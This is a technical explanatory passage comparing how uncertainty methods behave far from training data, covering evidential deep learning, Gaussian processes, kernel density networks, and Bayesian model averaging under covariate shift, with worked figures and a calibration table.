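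Evidential deep learning was the only network method that gave 0.5, provided the training penalty was weak enough. But its uncertainty was close to zero, as if it had been trained on many labels far out. A possible explanation is that the evidence also grows linearly with distance. If the evidence reaches 500 for each class, the score is 501/1,002 = 0.5 and the uncertainty is √(0.25/1,003) = 0.016. If the evidence grows nine times as fast for class 1 as for class 0, the score approaches 0.9, which would fit the results for dataset A.

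The Gaussian process also gave scores close to 0.5 with almost no uncertainty. As the training set grew, the data showed no variation in the log-odds, and the model predicted none anywhere. This prediction is correct here, and it might even be reasonable for somebody who expects a flat curve to stay flat. The result also shows that the high uncertainty on the other two data sets was not purely a response to missing data.

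Only the mixture gave both a score of 0.5 and an uncertainty of about 0.29, the standard deviation of the uniform prior. For this data set, the researchers could run the Gaussian process and the mixture with at most 2,000 training points, so the test doesn't show whether the mixture would have drifted with 10,000.

Grefsrud and colleagues did not test several popular alternatives, including Bayesian neural networks. They think the network methods might do better on bounded or discrete data, or with statistically independent features. They recommend that scientists generate simple data resembling their own and test their classifier on it. The results for A and B suggest that one generated data set is not enough, because a method can extrapolate correctly by luck.

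### Replacing the straight lines with densities

Dey and colleagues start from a trained ReLU network or a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. They try to preserve what the classifier has learned near the training data and change its behaviour only far from that data.

Random forests can also give extreme scores far from the training data. Each tree divides the input space into boxes and gives every point in a box the same score, the share of class 1 among the training points there. The outermost boxes extend to infinity. If one of them contains five training points, all from class 1, the tree gives every input in that box a score of 1, no matter how distant. Moving farther out in the box doesn't make the score more extreme, as it does in a network, or more cautious.

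A ReLU network also divides the input space into regions, within which its log-odds are exactly linear. The method, called a kernel density network (or kernel density forest if it starts from a forest), keeps these regions but not the linear functions. For each class, it fits a bell curve to the training points in each region, giving some weight to points in similar regions. The sum of these curves estimates the class's density, and Bayes' rule turns the densities into a score.

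This alone would not produce cautious scores. If two equally common classes have estimated densities of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻³⁰ at a distant input, Bayes' rule gives the first class a probability of almost 1. As in the mixture with two clouds, the class whose bell curve falls most slowly gets almost all the probability. Dey and colleagues therefore add the same tiny constant to the density of every class. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, the score at this input is 0.5, while at an input with densities of 0.2 and 0.05 it remains 0.8. They calculate the constant from the lowest density at any training point and reduce it as the number of training points grows.

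Far from the data, each class's score therefore returns to that class's share of the training set. At the hospital, a 95-year-old would get a score of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Dey and colleagues also prove that, near the data, the bias of the density estimates approaches zero as the number of points grows and the regions shrink.

Tests of the method used five artificial two-dimensional problems, with 45 repetitions, and one of the measures was the Hellinger distance from the true class frequency. With small training sets, the converted classifiers did better than the originals, even on familiar inputs. With larger training sets, the originals did as well or better in accuracy and calibration. Outside the training square, the originals gave overconfident scores, while the converted versions gave moderate ones.

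The moderate scores may not be closer to the true frequency. In one of the problems, each class consists of two bell-shaped clouds in opposite corners, with centres half a unit from each axis and a standard deviation of 0.25. At the point (2, 2), outside the training square, the same formula gives the class with a cloud in that corner a frequency of practically 1. A network that confidently continues the trend is right at that point, and a score of 0.5 is off by about 0.5. Dey and colleagues do not consider the score of 0.5 a failure, because they define the class share as the correct answer outside the support.

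Other researchers have tried to reduce overconfidence by training networks on extra inputs from outside the data and penalising confident scores on them. Dey and colleagues object that no finite collection can cover every input a network might receive, and that slightly altering an unfamiliar input can make the network overconfident again. Their constant doesn't require extra inputs, but it assumes that the bell curves describe the familiar region well.

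### Bayesian averaging under shift

An alternative to changing the network is to average its score over all the weights that the training data leave plausible. A Bayesian neural network does this by placing a prior on the weights and averaging over the posterior. The methods in the ring study only approximate this, so one might expect a more exact average to do better.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, tested Bayesian model averaging with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method approximates the posterior closely but takes hours on eight powerful processors even for small networks. They report accuracy, not the distance from the true frequency. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the Bayesian average was over five percentage points more accurate than a single network trained in the usual way. On heavily pixelated versions,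 its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network.

The same happened on some other shifts. Bayesian networks trained on handwritten digits did nearly 20 percentage points worse on house numbers than single networks of the same convolutional type. On digits with added fog or changed brightness, one version of the Bayesian network was no better than guessing, while an ordinary ensemble stayed above 90%. But the Bayesian networks did well when the digits were only rotated, shifted or stretched. On another set of photographs, they beat the single network but not the ensemble.

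In a set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black (value 0) in every training image, so their weights have no effect on the predictions for those images. The data therefore contain no information about these weights, just as they contained none about the effect of a drug when every patient took half a tablet. The posterior for the weights is the same as the prior, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws them at random from it.

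If noise or fog then brightens the corners, the random weights affect the output. Suppose that 100 corner pixels change from 0 to 1 and that each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1. Their total contribution to a neuron then has a standard deviation of √100 × 0.1 = 1, which can easily outweigh the digit's contribution. A single network ignores the corners because its training penalises large weights, which pushes the unused ones to zero.

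Ignoring the corners of the images is also an assumption about inputs the training data do not cover. It is reasonable for fog, which doesn't change which digit somebody wrote, but the single network would miss any useful information in the corners of new images. Izmailov and colleagues build a similar assumption into the Bayesian network with a prior that keeps weights small along directions in which the training images do not vary, and this improves its accuracy under shift.

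Adlam and colleagues had obtained more favourable results for Bayesian methods by measuring calibration. As the layers of a randomly initialised network become wider, the network turns into a Gaussian process, for which one can calculate or sample the posterior without dealing with individual weights. They compared this Gaussian process with an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using the same settings for both where possible:

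| Test images | Network: accuracy | Network: ECE | Gaussian process: accuracy | Gaussian process: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 57.6% | 0.283 | 60.9% | 0.031 |
| Light fog | 56.1% | 0.271 | 59.0% | 0.042 |
| Heavy fog | 28.7% | 0.420 | 28.9% | 0.134 |

The two methods are about equally accurate in heavy fog, but the network's calibration error is three times as large. Choosing the settings separately for the network improved its accuracy but barely changed its calibration. The researchers conclude that the poor calibration is partly due to the usual way of training, which produces a single set of weights.

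These results do not contradict those of Izmailov and colleagues, since a classifier can lose accuracy and still have scores that reflect how often it is right. The two studies also used different models. The table above also excludes noise and blur, which did the most damage to the Bayesian networks on photographs.

Adlam and colleagues also tested both methods on images of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten training classes. The network gave its top-ranked class an average probability of 0.72, and the Gaussian process gave its own 0.46. Unlike the Gaussian process on the rings, this one did not return to an even split, which would be 0.1 per class. It uses a different measure of similarity, derived from the network, and by that measure a house number can still resemble the training photographs.
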